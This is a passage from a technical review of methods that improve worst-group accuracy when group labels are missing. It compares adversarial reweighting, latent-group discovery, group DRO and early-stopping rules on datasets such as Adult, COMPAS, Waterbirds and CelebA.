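Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, replaced the free choice of weights with a second model, the adversary. It assigns each example a weight based on its input and label, and the main network trains on the weighted loss. The best adversary in their experiments was linear, so it could raise the weight of a simple region but not of scattered outliers. They did not use race or sex in training or tuning, and chose all settings by overall performance. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

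| Dataset (lowest AUC of any group) | Ordinary training | Chi-square training | Chi-square, threshold tuned for overall AUC | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Joint training did much worse on LSAC and COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the poor result on COMPAS. When they randomly flipped labels in the Adult data, chi-square training with $\alpha = 0.2$ performed about as well as the adversarial method until about 20% of the labels were wrong, then got sharply worse. This fits the theory, because at that point mislabelled examples can make up the entire protected group.

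The adversary's own gains were about 1 point, and on COMPAS it did worse than ordinary training. On Adult and LSAC it also raised the overall AUC by about 1 point. In the Adult data it gave high weights to everyone with a high income, the rarer class, including people the model already classified correctly. It was therefore correcting class imbalance as well as finding neglected groups.

### Methods that guess the groups

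Other methods try to recover the hidden groups and then protect them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these with its own method, a tree that repeatedly separates examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong. GEORGE clusters a trained network's internal features. ExMap clusters maps of the image regions that a trained network relied on. EIIL looks for the division of the data on which an ordinary model behaves least consistently. Garg and colleagues took most of the accuracies below from earlier papers.

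| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | Tuning | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Tuning | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 90.7% | 89.3% |

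On these two datasets, ExMap and the tree nearly match methods with group labels. They beat CVaR training by a wide margin because the hidden groups have a structure that they can exploit. Garg and colleagues explain why mistakes reveal it. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures, and an early model's answer follows the background 98% of the time. The model then errs on 98% of the mismatched pictures and 2% of the others, so the mismatched share of its mistakes is

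$$\frac{0.98 \cdot 0.05}{0.98 \cdot 0.05 + 0.02 \cdot 0.95} \approx 72\%.$$

Random errors in 5% of the labels weaken the signal, lowering the mismatched share to 42%, because most mislabelled pictures also look like mistakes. Garg and colleagues add that the method fails if the minority's features are easy to learn, since the early model then classifies the minority correctly.

In a more controlled comparison on five tabular benchmarks, the method in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reached an average worst-group accuracy of 72.6% with estimated groups and 73.7% with true ones. Group DRO with true groups reached 71.8%. Estimating the groups therefore lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, and the advantage over group DRO must come from other parts of the method. In one transfer test, accuracy fell with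 estimated groups and recovered with true ones, perhaps because the estimated groups did not match those in the test.

### Who used the group labels

A method that ignores group labels during training can still benefit from them if the experimenters use them to choose its settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that every method in its comparison relies on group labels in this way, because the experimenters keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy. In the table from Garg and colleagues, Just Train Twice tuned with group labels reaches 87% accuracy on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA. In the benchmark that tunes without group labels, it reaches 71% and 48%. Other differences between the experiments may account for part of the gap.

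On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training against an oracle that uses the worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the oracle's on average, and 31 points below on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses this rule where group labels are missing.

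The rule cannot detect a group that is a small part of every class. A model can also have high worst-group accuracy but low precision. Yang and colleagues found that models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have more false alarms among their predictions for the worst class.

Recent results show that a small amount of group information can be enough. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a labelled sample of between 3% and 15% of the validation data, depending on the dataset. Even a simplified version of its method beat ordinary training and four methods that infer groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a group-labelled reference set and 89.8% with about 60 reference examples. Accuracy fell to 82.5% when 30% of the reference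 set's class labels were wrong.

The same method reached 89.3% without any group labels, but it still used the Waterbirds validation set, in which the background does not predict the bird. Someone had to know about the background to build such a set. An engineer whose validation data come from the same source as the training data would not have this advantage.

### Which gains come from the objective

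True group labels help far more than the worst-group objective alone. On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO with labels beats CVaR training by 16 and 29 points. Averaged over twelve datasets, treating classes as groups gains about 5 points over ordinary training, while CVaR training loses 2. Using worst-class accuracy instead of average accuracy to decide when to stop training gains 13 points on six datasets, more than any method without group labels gained over ordinary training on the full benchmark.

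The objective itself produced the gains in the feedback simulation, the typewritten digits and the crime regression, where it reduced high losses while raising typical ones only slightly. In those cases the model was a linear classifier or regression that could not fit every group well, and a different model could correct many of the errors in the tail. Deep networks on noisy data usually meet neither condition. The marginal method has no comparable test on deep networks, and its most convincing results come from data with repeated labels.
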